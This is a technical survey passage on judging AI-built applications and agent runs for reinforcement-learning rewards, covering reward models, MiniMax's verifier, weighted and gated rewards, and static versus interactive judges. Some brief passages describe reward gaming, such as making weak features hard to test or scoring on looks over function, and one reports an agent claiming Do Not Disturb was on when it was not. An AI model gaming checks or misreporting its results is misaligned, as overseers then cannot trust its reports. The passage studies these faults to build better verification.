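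Liang and colleagues consider false fails conservative but safe, since they only trigger an unnecessary repair. That is reasonable when a developer uses the feedback to fix one application, but in reinforcement learning a false fail penalises working code.

The score also depends on how the scoring program treats unverifiable items. Suppose that of ten requirements, six work, two are broken and two are unverifiable. If unverifiable items count as zero, as they do in AppEvalPilot, the score is 0.60, and the generator is penalized for the judge's mistakes in operating the software. If the program leaves them out, the score is 6/8 = 0.75, but a generator could then raise its score by making its weak features hard to test.

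Running the test again avoids the choice if the second attempt succeeds. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) points out that an agent may carry out the same written test differently each time, so another attempt may well go better. The new attempt should start from a clean state, because otherwise the "buy milk" from the first attempt could still be in the list. *GUISpector* (2025), a system that checks requirements in interface prototypes, cleans the environment before and after every run. Repetition doesn't help against a systematic error, though. In one of Liang and colleagues' cases, the same mistake in addressing a control used up all five rounds.

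Liu and colleagues hide the test criteria from the agent that explores the application, so that its exploration can go beyond them. The harness tracks which lines of the application's code have run. After three interactions without progress, a second model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. A separate judging agent later searches the recorded screens and page structure to decide whether each criterion is met, and must cite evidence from the session.

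This approach may find unlisted faults, but the exploring agent may never take the action that a criterion depends on. The to-do application's load function runs when the page first opens, so most of its lines could already count as used, and the harness might not suggest a reload. The judging agent would then have to answer yes or no without the evidence it needs.

### Pass rates, grades and choices between two applications

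A pass rate is the simplest way to combine verdicts. Its meaning is clear, and a developer can look up which tests failed. However, each test normally has the same weight, so a feature split into five tests counts five times as much as a feature with one. Li and colleagues' WebDevJudge organises its criteria in a rubric tree, with broad goals at the top and checkable items at the ends of the branches.

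Pass rates also produce many ties. With 15 tests, only 16 scores are possible, and several of the eight rollouts for a prompt may well get the same one. Partial credit adds some scores in between. Liang and colleagues give half a point for "partial", so seven passes, two partial results and one failure make 80 percent. AppEvalPilot's "Uncertain" is hard to interpret because it covers both "partial" verdicts, which describe the application, and "unverifiable" ones, which describe the judge's session.

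An application can pass every test and still be confusing to use, because some qualities, such as usability, are hard to divide into tests. To grade usability, Liu and colleagues have one model list the strengths it finds in the trace and another list the defects. Neither model gives a score. A final judge checks both lists against the evidence and gives a grade from 0 to 5. The judge does this five times, and the program drops the highest and lowest grades, averages the other three and multiplies by 20. For example, grades of 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4 and 5 become a score of 73 out of 100.

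The repetition reduces random variation, which GRPO would otherwise magnify when equally good rollouts get slightly different grades.

A pairwise judge sees two applications for the same request and picks the better one. This can be easier than giving consistent grades, and it suits qualities such as how responsive a game feels. Since language-model judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, Chi and colleagues have their judge compare every pair in both orders and average its agreement with the human choice. If the judge picks whichever application comes first both times, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half. The swap stops the bias from favouring one application but doesn't reduce the bias itself.

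A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either application is any good. If two to-do lists both lose their items, one of them still wins. Pairwise comparison also takes more judgments in training, which needs a number for each rollout. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 56 comparisons, while scoring each rollout separately takes eight judgments. For a batch of 384 prompts, that means 21,504 comparisons instead of 3,072 scores.

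### A reward model that reads traces

A reward model can learn from pairwise choices and still score one application at a time. Chi and colleagues' version takes the user's request, the source code and the interaction trace, and outputs a single number r. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

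P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))

If the to-do list that keeps its items scores 2.4 and the one that loses them scores 1.4, the difference is 1, and the model's predicted probability that a person will choose the first list is about 73 percent.

For each pair in the training data, a person has already chosen a winner w and a loser l. The loss measures how badly the scores fit that choice:

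L = −log σ(r(x, y_w, τ_w) − r(x, y_l, τ_l))

where x is the request, y the source code and τ the trace. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

When the model ranks a pair incorrectly, the loss is high and training pushes the two scores apart strongly, while a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

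The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a pass rate of 0.75. GRPO can still use such scores because it subtracts the group's average from each one.

Chi and colleagues started from Qwen-3.5-9B, a language model that also accepts images and video, and added a small output layer that produces the score. They trained it on 20,160 private pairs from Code Arena, a website where users send a request to two unnamed models, try both results and vote. The pairs have the same structure as the evaluation set, most of which the researchers released. That set leaves out ties, websites that failed to build and votes from users who spent less than one minute or more than ten minutes on the websites. As a result, the reward model never learned to score a failed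 build.

The reward model takes the trace as video, together with the text of the agent's actions and any reasoning. The researchers froze the vision encoder, which turns images into a form the language model can process, so training changed only the language model and the new output layer. Freezing saves memory and preserves what the encoder learned from far more images than 20,160 pairs can provide, but it also means this training can't teach the encoder to detect small visual details it misses. Training went through the pairs once, 32 at a time, for 630 updates, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. All training pairs are older than the evaluation pairs, so the test measures how well the reward model works on newer websites.

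Song and colleagues (2026) also base a reward model on video, but theirs judges whether a computer-use agent has completed a user's task. Video works for agents of any design because it doesn't depend on how they record their reasoning and actions.

Once trained, a reward model needs no list of tests and can learn preferences that nobody has written down. But it doesn't explain its scores, so a developer can't tell from them which feature failed. The scores also reflect how the voters used the websites. In the evaluation set, the median user spent about three minutes with the websites before voting. A to-do list that loses its items on reload can still win a vote if the user never reloads the page, and the reward model then learns to prefer that list.

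## Combining build, interaction and appearance into one reward

A good application builds, works and looks right. A judge can check these separately, but the training program needs one number for each rollout. The reward designer has to decide how far an attractive layout can make up for a button that doesn't work, and what score to give an application that doesn't build at all.

### MiniMax's three layers

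MiniMax's interactive judge is called Agent-as-a-Verifier. Human experts write the rubrics, and the judge checks each application in three layers, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report on its M2 models.

| Layer | Question | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Does it build and run? | Files exist and have valid syntax, dependencies install, the build succeeds, the server starts, the page loads without JavaScript errors |
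| Interaction | Do the core functions work? | Expected controls are present, buttons and forms respond, the main workflows run from start to finish |
| Visual | Is the interface well designed? | Professional layout, clear visual hierarchy, harmonious colours, modern design standards |

If an application fails the execution layer, the judge rejects it immediately. Otherwise, an agent opens it in a sandbox through Playwright, tries the main features and observes how the application's state changes. The agent marks each criterion as pass or fail and must cite evidence for each verdict.

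The faulty to-do application would probably pass the execution layer, because looking up a missing entry in the browser's storage doesn't normally cause an error. It could also score well in the visual layer, so the interaction layer may be the only one that detects the fault.

The judge's score is the pass rate across the layers. MiniMax gives no explicit weights, so a layer with more criteria presumably counts for more. The applications that remain have all passed every execution criterion, so those criteria don't distinguish between them.

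### What MiniMax uses for training

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* clearly describes one use of this score in training, rejection sampling. A model makes many attempts at building applications, the judge scores them, and MiniMax discards the weak ones. MiniMax then trains the M2 models to imitate the rest through supervised fine-tuning.

Here, a false fail by the judge can remove a good example from the training data, but it doesn't push the generator away from working code as it can in reinforcement learning. A false pass is more harmful because it can add a broken application to the examples the generator imitates.

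MiniMax's reinforcement learning uses a separate formula for the reward at each step t:

r(t) = α · r_process(t) + β · r_speed(t) + r_perf(t)

The process term covers the model's intermediate behavior, such as formatting errors in its tool calls. The speed term rewards finishing sooner, and the performance term measures success at the task. MiniMax presents Agent-as-a-Verifier as a foundation for reinforcement learning with reliable reward signals, but doesn't say whether the performance term for applications is the three-layer pass rate. The report is therefore good evidence that MiniMax uses the layers to select training data, but weaker evidence that it uses them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

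Besides the visual layer, MiniMax used design guidelines to improve appearance. Its experts noticed that early models overused template-like gradient backgrounds, so they wrote the guidelines into the instructions for generating examples. MiniMax then left out parts of these instructions during training so that the model would follow them by default. Any improvement in the look of M2's applications could come from these guidelines as well as from the judge.

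MiniMax also uses several layers of checks to select slide decks for training. It checks whether the code runs, has an agent judge whether the result is functionally correct, applies simple layout rules, and has a visual model score the rendered slides. Slide decks usually have little to operate, and an image of a slide shows most of what the audience will see, so a judge that doesn't click misses much less than it would with a to-do list app.

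### VIBE, MiniMax's own benchmark

MiniMax's *Why We Built VIBE Bench* (2026) applies the same three layers to a benchmark for complete applications. VIBE covers websites, scientific simulations, Android apps, iOS apps and server software. MiniMax ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on applications deployed in containers and averaged three runs. It published these scores with its M2.1 model:

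| Subset | M2.1 | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 91.5 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Simulation | 87.1 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 89.2 |
| Android | 89.7 | 69.2 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 78.7 |
| iOS | 88.0 | 39.5 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 75.8 |
| Backend | 86.7 | 67.8 | 90.8 | 98.0 | 78.7 |
| Average | 88.6 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.7 | 82.4 |

M2.1 came second to Claude Opus 4.5 on average and first on websites. Over 40 percent of its improvement over M2 comes from iOS apps. M2's published average is slightly higher than 66.8, the mean of its five scores.

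MiniMax built the VIBE benchmark, tested its own model on it and reported the score. It also says it used the same kind of judge to filter the M2 series' training data. A model trained on applications the judge accepted may score higher on VIBE than it would if a different judge or human users rated its work. MiniMax has since released VIBE publicly, so other researchers can check the results.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes VIBE-Pro, a later version that was still internal. Claude Code again checked both function and appearance. M2.7 scored 55.6, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.0. The previous MiniMax model, M2.5, scored 54.2, so M2.7 improved only slightly on this test.

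### A weighted sum

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, trained two small models on a reward with explicit weights:

r = 0.6 · r_vision + 0.3 · r_agent + 0.1 · r_metrics + r_penalty

r_vision is a vision model's grade of a screenshot of the page, and r_agent is the share of attempted interactions that succeed. The metrics term gives small bonuses for code with a realistic structure and interactive behaviour. The penalties include −0.2 for invalid code and −0.05 for external images.

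The formula above is from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text includes the penalties in the code term, which has a weight of 0.1. A penalty of −0.2 would then lower the reward by only 0.02, instead of by as much as two thirds of a perfect interaction score.

r_agent is the fraction of attempted actions that succeed. A program lists the buttons, links and input fields on the page and labels them in a screenshot. A vision model then suggests actions, such as filling in a field and pressing a button, and the program carries them out. An action succeeds if, for example, the expected text appears or an important element changes. It fails if the program detects an error or no change.

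These tests are based on the finished page, so they can't detect a feature that the generator left out. A to-do list whose only feature is a working Save button could score 1.0, while a fuller one with ten buttons, two of them broken, would score 0.8.

The vision score has a related problem because its rubric gives up to two of the four basic points for visible components such as buttons, tables and tabs, whether or not they work. Suppose a polished page whose controls all fail gets 0.9 for vision and 0 for interaction, while a plain page that works perfectly gets 0.3 and 1.0. Without the reward's smaller terms, the polished page scores 0.54 and the plain page 0.48.

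Both models improved despite these weaknesses. Tsai and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on example websites, then trained it with PPO, using either the vision score alone or the combined reward. They tested the trained models on their own benchmark, which has 219 tasks and about 3,000 interaction tests. For ordinary websites and 3D simulations, they calculated accuracy by counting a fully completed test as 1, a partly completed one as 0.5 and a build failure as 0.

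| Model and training | Build failures, ordinary websites | Accuracy, ordinary websites | Accuracy, 3D simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned only | 56.3% | 26.1% | 32.4% |
| with vision reward | 41.4% | 38.8% | 36.5% |
| with combined reward | 36.1% | 41.8% | 37.4% |
| MiMo-7B, fine-tuned only | 58.7% | 23.8% | 17.2% |
| with vision reward | 51.4% | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| with combined reward | 40.2% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

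The benchmark's tests existed before the models generated their pages, so a missing feature lowers a model's score. The training reward doesn't penalize missing features, so the improvement on the benchmark is more convincing than a rise in the reward would be.

The advantage of the combined reward on ordinary websites seems to come mostly from fewer build failures. Dividing accuracy by the share of websites that built gives about 66 percent for Qwen with the vision reward and 65 percent with the combined one. For MiMo, both figures are about 56 percent. These figures don't show that websites worked better once they were running, but the combined reward may have helped the models build websites for harder requests, which would hide some improvement in function.

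Qwen's 3D simulations allow a cleaner comparison because none of them failed to build. There, the result with the combined reward was only 0.9 percentage points higher than with the vision reward. That difference could easily be noise, since the evaluator disagreed with human labels on 15 of 100 ordinary websites in a separate check of the model with the combined reward.

Tsai and colleagues also trained on each part of the reward alone. The vision reward produced attractive pages that often didn't work, while the interaction reward produced simple pages that passed more interactions. The code term kept applications building but didn't help much with appearance or function. The combined reward gave the most balanced results. Each reward improved its own metric, which is unsurprising because the metrics in this comparison resemble the rewards.

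With the code term fixed at 0.1, moving weight from vision to interaction raised the share of applications that passed every suggested interaction from about 28 to 37 percent, and build success from about 58 to 64 percent. But the vision score was highest, at about 0.70, when vision had a weight of 0.8. The researchers chose 0.6 for vision and 0.3 for interaction as a compromise.

They also used a quick filter to avoid building code with obvious faults, such as a missing export statement. They introduced it to save time, but training without it raised build failures from 36.1 to 49.5 percent and lowered accuracy from 41.8 to 39.0 percent.

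WebGen-Agent, another system for training website generators, also adds an appearance score to a testing score, but does so separately for each round of revisions.

### A gate before the other scores

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WebVibe*, put a gate in front of the weighted sum:

R = g · (0.5F + 0.5V)

The models were trained to build multi-page websites from a description, screenshots and a set of images. The gate g is 1 if the code is complete, starts without runtime errors and displays something. Otherwise g is 0, which makes the whole reward 0. F is the share of functional checks that the website passes. V is the website's average visual similarity to reference screenshots, as judged by a vision-language model.

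Unlike the interaction tests in *WebUIProof*'s reward, the functional checks come from a plan that exists before the generator writes any code. A program turns the plan into a fixed list of actions, and a browser replays them on every rollout. No model has to choose the actions, so the checks are fast and the same for every rollout. For a check c that takes the page from state a to state b, the rule is

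Pass(c; a → b) = Δ(a, b) ∧ Φ(c; a → b)

Δ requires a visible change in the page's content, and Φ requires that change to be the right one. After a search, for example, matching items must appear and the others must disappear. A button that only changes its own colour fails. For navigation, the browser's Back button must also return to the previous page.

A fixed list of checks catches missing features, but it can also fail features that work. In one example, the replay program couldn't find a search field by its label, so the check would have failed even if the search worked. The checks cover navigation and common controls, such as filters, tabs and forms, but not reloading.

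The visual score also depends on navigation, because any reference state that the browser can't reach scores 0. Suppose a website passes all ten functional checks and scores 0.9 on each of four reference states. Its reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If a broken link causes one check to fail and makes one state unreachable, the functional score F falls to 0.9 and the visual score V falls to 0.675. The reward drops to about 0.79, and more than two thirds of the loss comes from the visual score.

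This rule prevents a website from earning full marks for a beautiful front page when its other pages can't be reached. It also means that wrongly failing a link lowers the reward more than wrongly failing a button that doesn't lead to a new state.

Jiang and colleagues tested the training on 66 interactive multi-page projects from Vision2Web, an outside benchmark that uses an agent to check functions, and on their own WebVibeBench, where the score is the reward formula above multiplied by 100. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

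| Training | Vision2Web, function | Vision2Web, appearance | WebVibeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 22.2 | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example websites | 34.3 | 21.2 | 69.7 |
| Then GRPO, 100 steps | 43.4 | 36.2 | 71.6 |
| Or GRPO with replay feedback, 100 steps | 50.5 | 38.6 | 73.7 |
| Same with 200 steps | 55.2 | 41.3 | 77.4 |

The Vision2Web results are stronger evidence than the WebVibeBench results, because WebVibeBench uses the same kind of websites and checks as the training. GRPO with the gated reward raised the function score by 9 points and the appearance score by 15. According to Jiang and colleagues, the fine-tuned model often repeated blocks of code until it ran out of space. The gate gives such unfinished code a reward of 0, so the generator learned to finish its websites. Part of the gain in both scores may therefore come from the websites being complete.

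The paper doesn't compare the gate with a softer penalty or test other weights, so its results support the reward as a whole but not the choice of 0.5 for each half.

A single number also doesn't identify which click failed, so Jiang and colleagues use replay feedback. They give a copy of the generator a log of the replay and four screenshots, which show the reference website and the generated one before and after the first failed action. The copy then recalculates the probability of each token in the generated code, and training moves the generator towards those probabilities. The finished model doesn't need this feedback.

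After the same 100 steps, this feedback added 7.1 points to the Vision2Web function score compared with GRPO alone. The log by itself added 3.3 points, and the log with one screenshot added 6.3, so most of the gain on that score didn't require the before-and-after pictures. But on WebVibeBench, only the version with all four screenshots clearly improved on GRPO.

Their work also provides some evidence for filtering training examples, as MiniMax does with its three layers. After one pass through 10,000 examples, a model fine-tuned on verified websites scored 54.6 on WebVibeBench, compared with 47.1 for one fine-tuned on unverified websites. The benchmark uses similar checks to the filter, so the benefit could be smaller for other websites.

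### Fixed penalties for failures

Multiplying the other scores by zero when the build fails works if those scores lie between 0 and 1. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can give negative scores, and zero has no special meaning on its scale. An application that fails to build could then get 0 and beat one that runs but scores −1.

Chi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a generator with their reward model, which had never seen a failed application. They gave each kind of failure a fixed reward:

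| Failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| No build submitted | −5 |
| Build fails | −4.5 |
| Environment crashes | −4 |
| Page doesn't render | −3.5 |

An application that runs receives the reward model's score, minus a penalty if the output gets too close to the length limit. The researchers used the same failure checks when they trained the generator with a reward model that reads only code, so both versions of the generator had the same incentive to produce applications that run.

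Chi and colleagues' different penalties help when every rollout in a group fails. A rollout that builds but doesn't render scores higher than one that doesn't build, so training can still move the generator in a useful direction. *WebVibe*'s gate would give all of them 0, leaving GRPO no difference to learn from.

The drawback is that a large penalty can shrink the differences in advantage between applications that run. The two to-do lists, with reward-model scores of 2.4 and 1.4, have advantages of +1 and −1 in a group of their own. If a third rollout fails to build and gets −4.5, the advantages become about +0.87, +0.54 and −1.40. Training then reinforces both lists, including the one that loses its items.

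With fixed penalties, adding 10 to every reward-model score would also change the advantages. The failed build would still get −4.5, so the two lists would have advantages of +0.77 and +0.64, less than half as far apart as before. A penalty that suits one reward model may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

The harness can also cause a crash. If a sandbox runs out of memory for reasons unrelated to the generated code, a good application gets −4. A mistake in this layer can distort the reward far more than a wrong verdict about one button.

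### How the choice of weights changes training

An invented group of three applications shows how these choices interact. Application A looks good (V = 0.9) but mostly doesn't work (F = 0.2). Application B is plain (V = 0.4) but mostly works (F = 0.8). Application C doesn't build, so the gate sets its reward to 0.

| Application | F | V | 0.5F + 0.5V | 0.3F + 0.7V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attractive | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
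| B, functional | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C, no build | – | – | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, B is slightly ahead. With weights of 0.3 on function and 0.7 on appearance, A wins clearly. The order changes at a function weight of about 0.45, so weights as close as 0.4 and 0.5 give opposite rankings. *WebUIProof* gives vision twice the weight of interaction, which would also put A first if the other terms were equal.

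The effect on training also depends on the rest of the group. The next table uses equal weights and the GRPO formula, and includes a case where the judge makes one mistake about B. B's F of 0.8 means it passed four of five checks. If the judge wrongly marks one of those four as broken, F falls to 0.6 and B's reward falls to 0.50, below A's 0.55.

| Application | Advantage with C | Advantage without C | With C and one false fail | Without C and one false fail |
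|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attractive | +0.61 | −1 | +0.81 | +1 |
| B, functional | +0.80 | +1 | +0.60 | −1 |
| C, no build | −1.41 | – | −1.41 | – |

When C is in the group, training makes both A and B more likely, even though four fifths of A's functions are broken. The generator mainly learns to produce software that builds. The false fail swaps the ranking of A and B but changes their advantages only slightly.

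Without C, the generator's update depends entirely on the small difference between A and B. The update favours B when the verdicts are correct, but a single false fail on B would make it favour A just as strongly. More checks would help. If B had passed 16 of 20, one false fail would lower its reward only to 0.575, which is still higher than A's.

Real groups are usually larger, so one mistake rarely reverses every advantage. But as training reduces build failures, fewer groups contain an application like C. The judge's verdicts on function and appearance, including the mistaken ones, then have more influence on the generator.

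## Checking whether another agent completed its task

When a computer-use agent orders a book or turns on a phone's Bluetooth, the judge must check whether the agent left the shop or phone in the state the user asked for. The simplest approach is to give a static judge the agent's interaction trace.

### Rewards from a static judge

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train small models on live websites. The agent ends a run with a "done" command that contains its final answer. GPT-4.1 then reads the task, the answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

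For each action in the list, the harness compares the page before and after and adds a line describing the effect. It can report, for example, that a click had no visible effect, or that a field contains "New York, NY" when the agent typed something else. Such details could easily be missing from three screenshots. However, the harness reports only the kinds of change it is programmed to look for.

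The verdict counts only if the run passes a gate:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ended because the agent kept replying in the wrong format | −1 |
| The agent broke the format, ran out of steps or gave no final answer | 0 |
| The agent finished, and the judge's verdict was "failure" or unreadable | 0 |
| The agent finished in the right format, and the judge's verdict was "success" | 1 |

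If the judge times out or the infrastructure fails, the training program can leave the run out of the update. This avoids a penalty such as the fixed reward of −4 that Chi and colleagues give when the environment crashes.

The agent makes five attempts at each task, and the training program discards the group if all five get the same reward. If all five attempts fail but the judge mistakenly passes one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the program keeps a group it should have discarded. The GRPO formula then gives the passed attempt an advantage of +2, which trains the agent to repeat a failure.

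Judging one training run with GPT-4.1 took 43,200 calls and cost about $545. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on GPT-4.1's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8 percent of 500 new agent runs. The comparison used no human labels, so the small judge may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes too. On three web benchmarks, which were also scored by language-model judges, the agent's average success rate rose from 52.0 percent before reinforcement learning to 68.4 percent with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 68.3 percent with the small one.

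### What scripts and static judges get wrong

Many benchmarks check each task with a rule-based script instead of a model. The script compares the result with an expected answer, file or database record. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, tested both methods against expert labels for 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks.

Of the runs that the benchmarks' rules passed, 83.8 percent had really succeeded (precision), but the rules passed only 55.9 percent of the successful runs (recall). For every 100 runs that the experts considered successful, the rules passed about 67 runs in total, of which 56 were real successes. The benchmarks therefore under-reported the agents' success by about a third. For example, a rule can fail an agent that finds a valid listing for a phone because the rule's author had a different listing in mind.

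The static judges made the opposite mistake more often. The most precise of the 12, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8 percent and a recall of 83.1 percent, so about three in ten of its passes were false. These models are old, but Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge reached only 72.8 percent precision on the same benchmark, where it lacked most of the feedback text it had learned to use.

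Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, such as buying extra products. If the reward depended only on success, an agent that bought the right book and three others would still receive full reward. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for such actions, the experts agreed only about 7 percent of the time.

Test scripts still reject valid work in newer benchmarks. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had two annotators review the runs that scripts had failed on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Both annotators judged 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed runs successful, roughly a fifth of the total. In one, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names contained only variants such as "Mount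 Hua.jpg". The researchers found no runs that the scripts had wrongly passed.

### Probing the live environment

A judge that sees only the agent's screenshots can't check facts that never appeared in them. For example, if an agent has to take two photos, screenshots of the camera app may not show whether it saved them, and even a person couldn't tell from the screenshots. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to work out what to check and another to look it up in the live environment.

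The first model, the reasoner, reads the task, lists the evidence that would confirm success and writes a probing task of at most 20 words. For "Take one photo", it wrote "Find the most recently taken photo in the gallery." For a task to save a contact, the probing task was to find the contact's phone number. In the main tests, the reasoner was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

After the agent finishes, an acting model carries out the probing task on the same phone. The acting model was usually V-Droid, an 8-billion-parameter model that specialises in operating phones. It can take no more steps than the agent did.

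ProRe then condenses the agent's run and the probe into short claims, such as "two new photos are in the gallery". The reasoner checks where the two sets of claims confirm or contradict each other and returns "success" or "failure". It can also write a better probing task and try again.

On more than 3,000 runs from three Android benchmarks, ProRe's verdicts were 93.7 percent accurate on average, compared with 88.4 percent for the best static judge. Accuracy can be misleading when an agent rarely succeeds, though. One agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed only 7.9 percent of its tasks, so a judge that failed every run would have been 92.1 percent accurate. Dai and colleagues therefore also report F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

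F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. On UI-TARS's runs, the best static judge had an F1 of 25.0 out of 100, and ProRe had 66.7.

The same problem affects training, because weak agents produce few successes to find. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and a judge is right with probability a on both successes and failures, the share of its passes that are genuine is

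pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

The share of a judge's passes that are correct depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the judge is right about 90 percent of successful runs and 90 percent of failed ones, 93 percent of its passes are correct when the agent succeeds in 60 percent of its runs, but only half are correct when the agent succeeds in 10 percent.

Probing can also introduce mistakes. In a test on V-Droid's runs, the judge gave false passes to 7.7 percent of runs and false fails to 3.4 percent when it didn't probe. Simple, unplanned probing reduced false passes to 2.6 percent but raised false fails to 7.9 percent, probably because the acting model couldn't always find evidence that was there. Planning the probing tasks and comparing claims brought false fails back down to 3.4 percent, while false passes rose slightly, also to 3.4 percent.

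Accuracy also depended on which model served as the reasoner. With GPT-5, it was 86.2 percent on V-Droid's runs, below the best static judge's 89.6 percent.

ProRe costs about 6.3 cents per run, while the static judges cost 1.0 to 1.7 cents. Dai and colleagues estimate that its accuracy roughly offsets the extra cost, because the agent needs fewer runs to produce the same number of correctly recognised successes. They estimate that 1,000 such successes would cost $1,749 with ProRe and $1,767 with the best static judge.

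### A book order

Cui and colleagues use a book purchase to explain interactive checking. In an invented version of their example, an agent finds the right book, enters an address, clicks "Place order" and reports that it has ordered the book. Its last screenshot shows a loading symbol. A static judge's only evidence that the order went through is the click on the right button and the agent's report.

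An interactive judge opens the shop's orders page, waits for it to load and compares it with the request.

| What the orders page shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One new order for the book | Completed |
| No new order, even after a reload | Not completed |
| A new order for a different book with the same title | Not completed |
| Two new orders for the book | Completed, with an unwanted side effect |
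| Only an order for the book from last week | Not completed |
| A login page that the judge can't get past | Unverifiable |

If the page shows an order from last week, the judge needs to know when the run started or what the page showed beforehand to recognise that the order is old. Otherwise, it could pass an agent that did nothing.

Cui and colleagues' judge, VAGEN, first checks a summary of the agent's actions and the final screenshot. If those don't show whether the agent completed its task, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the live software's interface only if it still can't tell.

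In one reported run, the agent had to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu, a desktop operating system. The agent tried to click the switch, but the menu closed, and the agent reported success anyway. VAGEN found no screenshot of the switch taken after the click, so it took a new one, which showed a notification that Do Not Disturb should have hidden. VAGEN first opened the wrong menu, then found the switch still off, confirmed this with shell commands and marked the run as failed.

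### Whether checking is easier than doing

To buy the book, the agent has to search, fill in forms and pay, while the judge only has to read one page. Cui and colleagues argue that many tasks are easier to check than to do, and compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles:

| Role | OSWorld-Verified | Average steps | AndroidWorld | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 55.9% | 28.5 | 62.1% | 23.6 |
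| Judge | 83.1% | 17.4 | 93.1% | 16.5 |

The paper calls both percentages success rates, but the agent's is the share of tasks it completed, while the judge's matches its accuracy in classifying the agent's runs as successes or failures, measured against the benchmark's own results. A judge that passed every OSWorld-Verified run without checking it would also score 55.9 percent, and a static judge that saw only the final screenshot scored 70.2 percent. The judge's higher score is therefore weak evidence that checking through the interface is easier than doing the task.

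Dai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving V-Droid both the probing tasks and the original ones. On three benchmarks, it completed 64 to 67 percent of the probing tasks and 28 to 54 percent of the original ones, and the probing tasks took about half as many steps. This supports the claim for phone tasks, although V-Droid still failed about a third of the probing tasks.

The advantage probably disappears for some tasks. A judge may have to repeat the whole search to check that an agent found the cheapest flight. In another of Dai and colleagues' tasks, the agent must log the reimbursable expenses from a list. The probe can show which expenses the agent logged, but the judge must also work out which were reimbursable.

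VAGEN's results give a cleaner measure of what interaction adds. Its accuracy in judging Claude's OSWorld-Verified runs fell from 83.1 to 78.5 percent without the tools for operating the live system. Against human labels, the full system was 92.9 percent accurate, compared with 87.3 for ProRe and 84.7 for the best static judge, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cui and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B using these judges' verdicts as rewards. The model completed 22.4 percent of OSWorld-Verified tasks before training, 34.3 percent after training with VAGEN's verdicts, and 30.5 percent after training with ProRe's.

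### Interactive and static judges on the same runs

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for judges. Its 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs cover web search, data systems (files and Postgres databases) and graphical interfaces (office programs). The judges have 60 tools: 22 for search, 23 for data systems and 15 for graphical interfaces.

The researchers tested two models as judges, first with only the recorded run and then with the tools and a live environment. Each score is the F1 averaged over three repetitions.

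| Tasks in | Tasks | Runs | GPT-5 mini, static | GPT-5 mini, interactive | DeepSeek V3.2, static | DeepSeek V3.2, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 9 | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 52 | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 24 | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 18 | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 21 | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
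| Word | 12 | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 19 | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Overall | 155 | 516 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Interaction helped both models in every category and raised overall scores by about 13 points. PowerPoint tasks benefited most and database tasks least, perhaps because a log of database commands already shows most of what an agent did.

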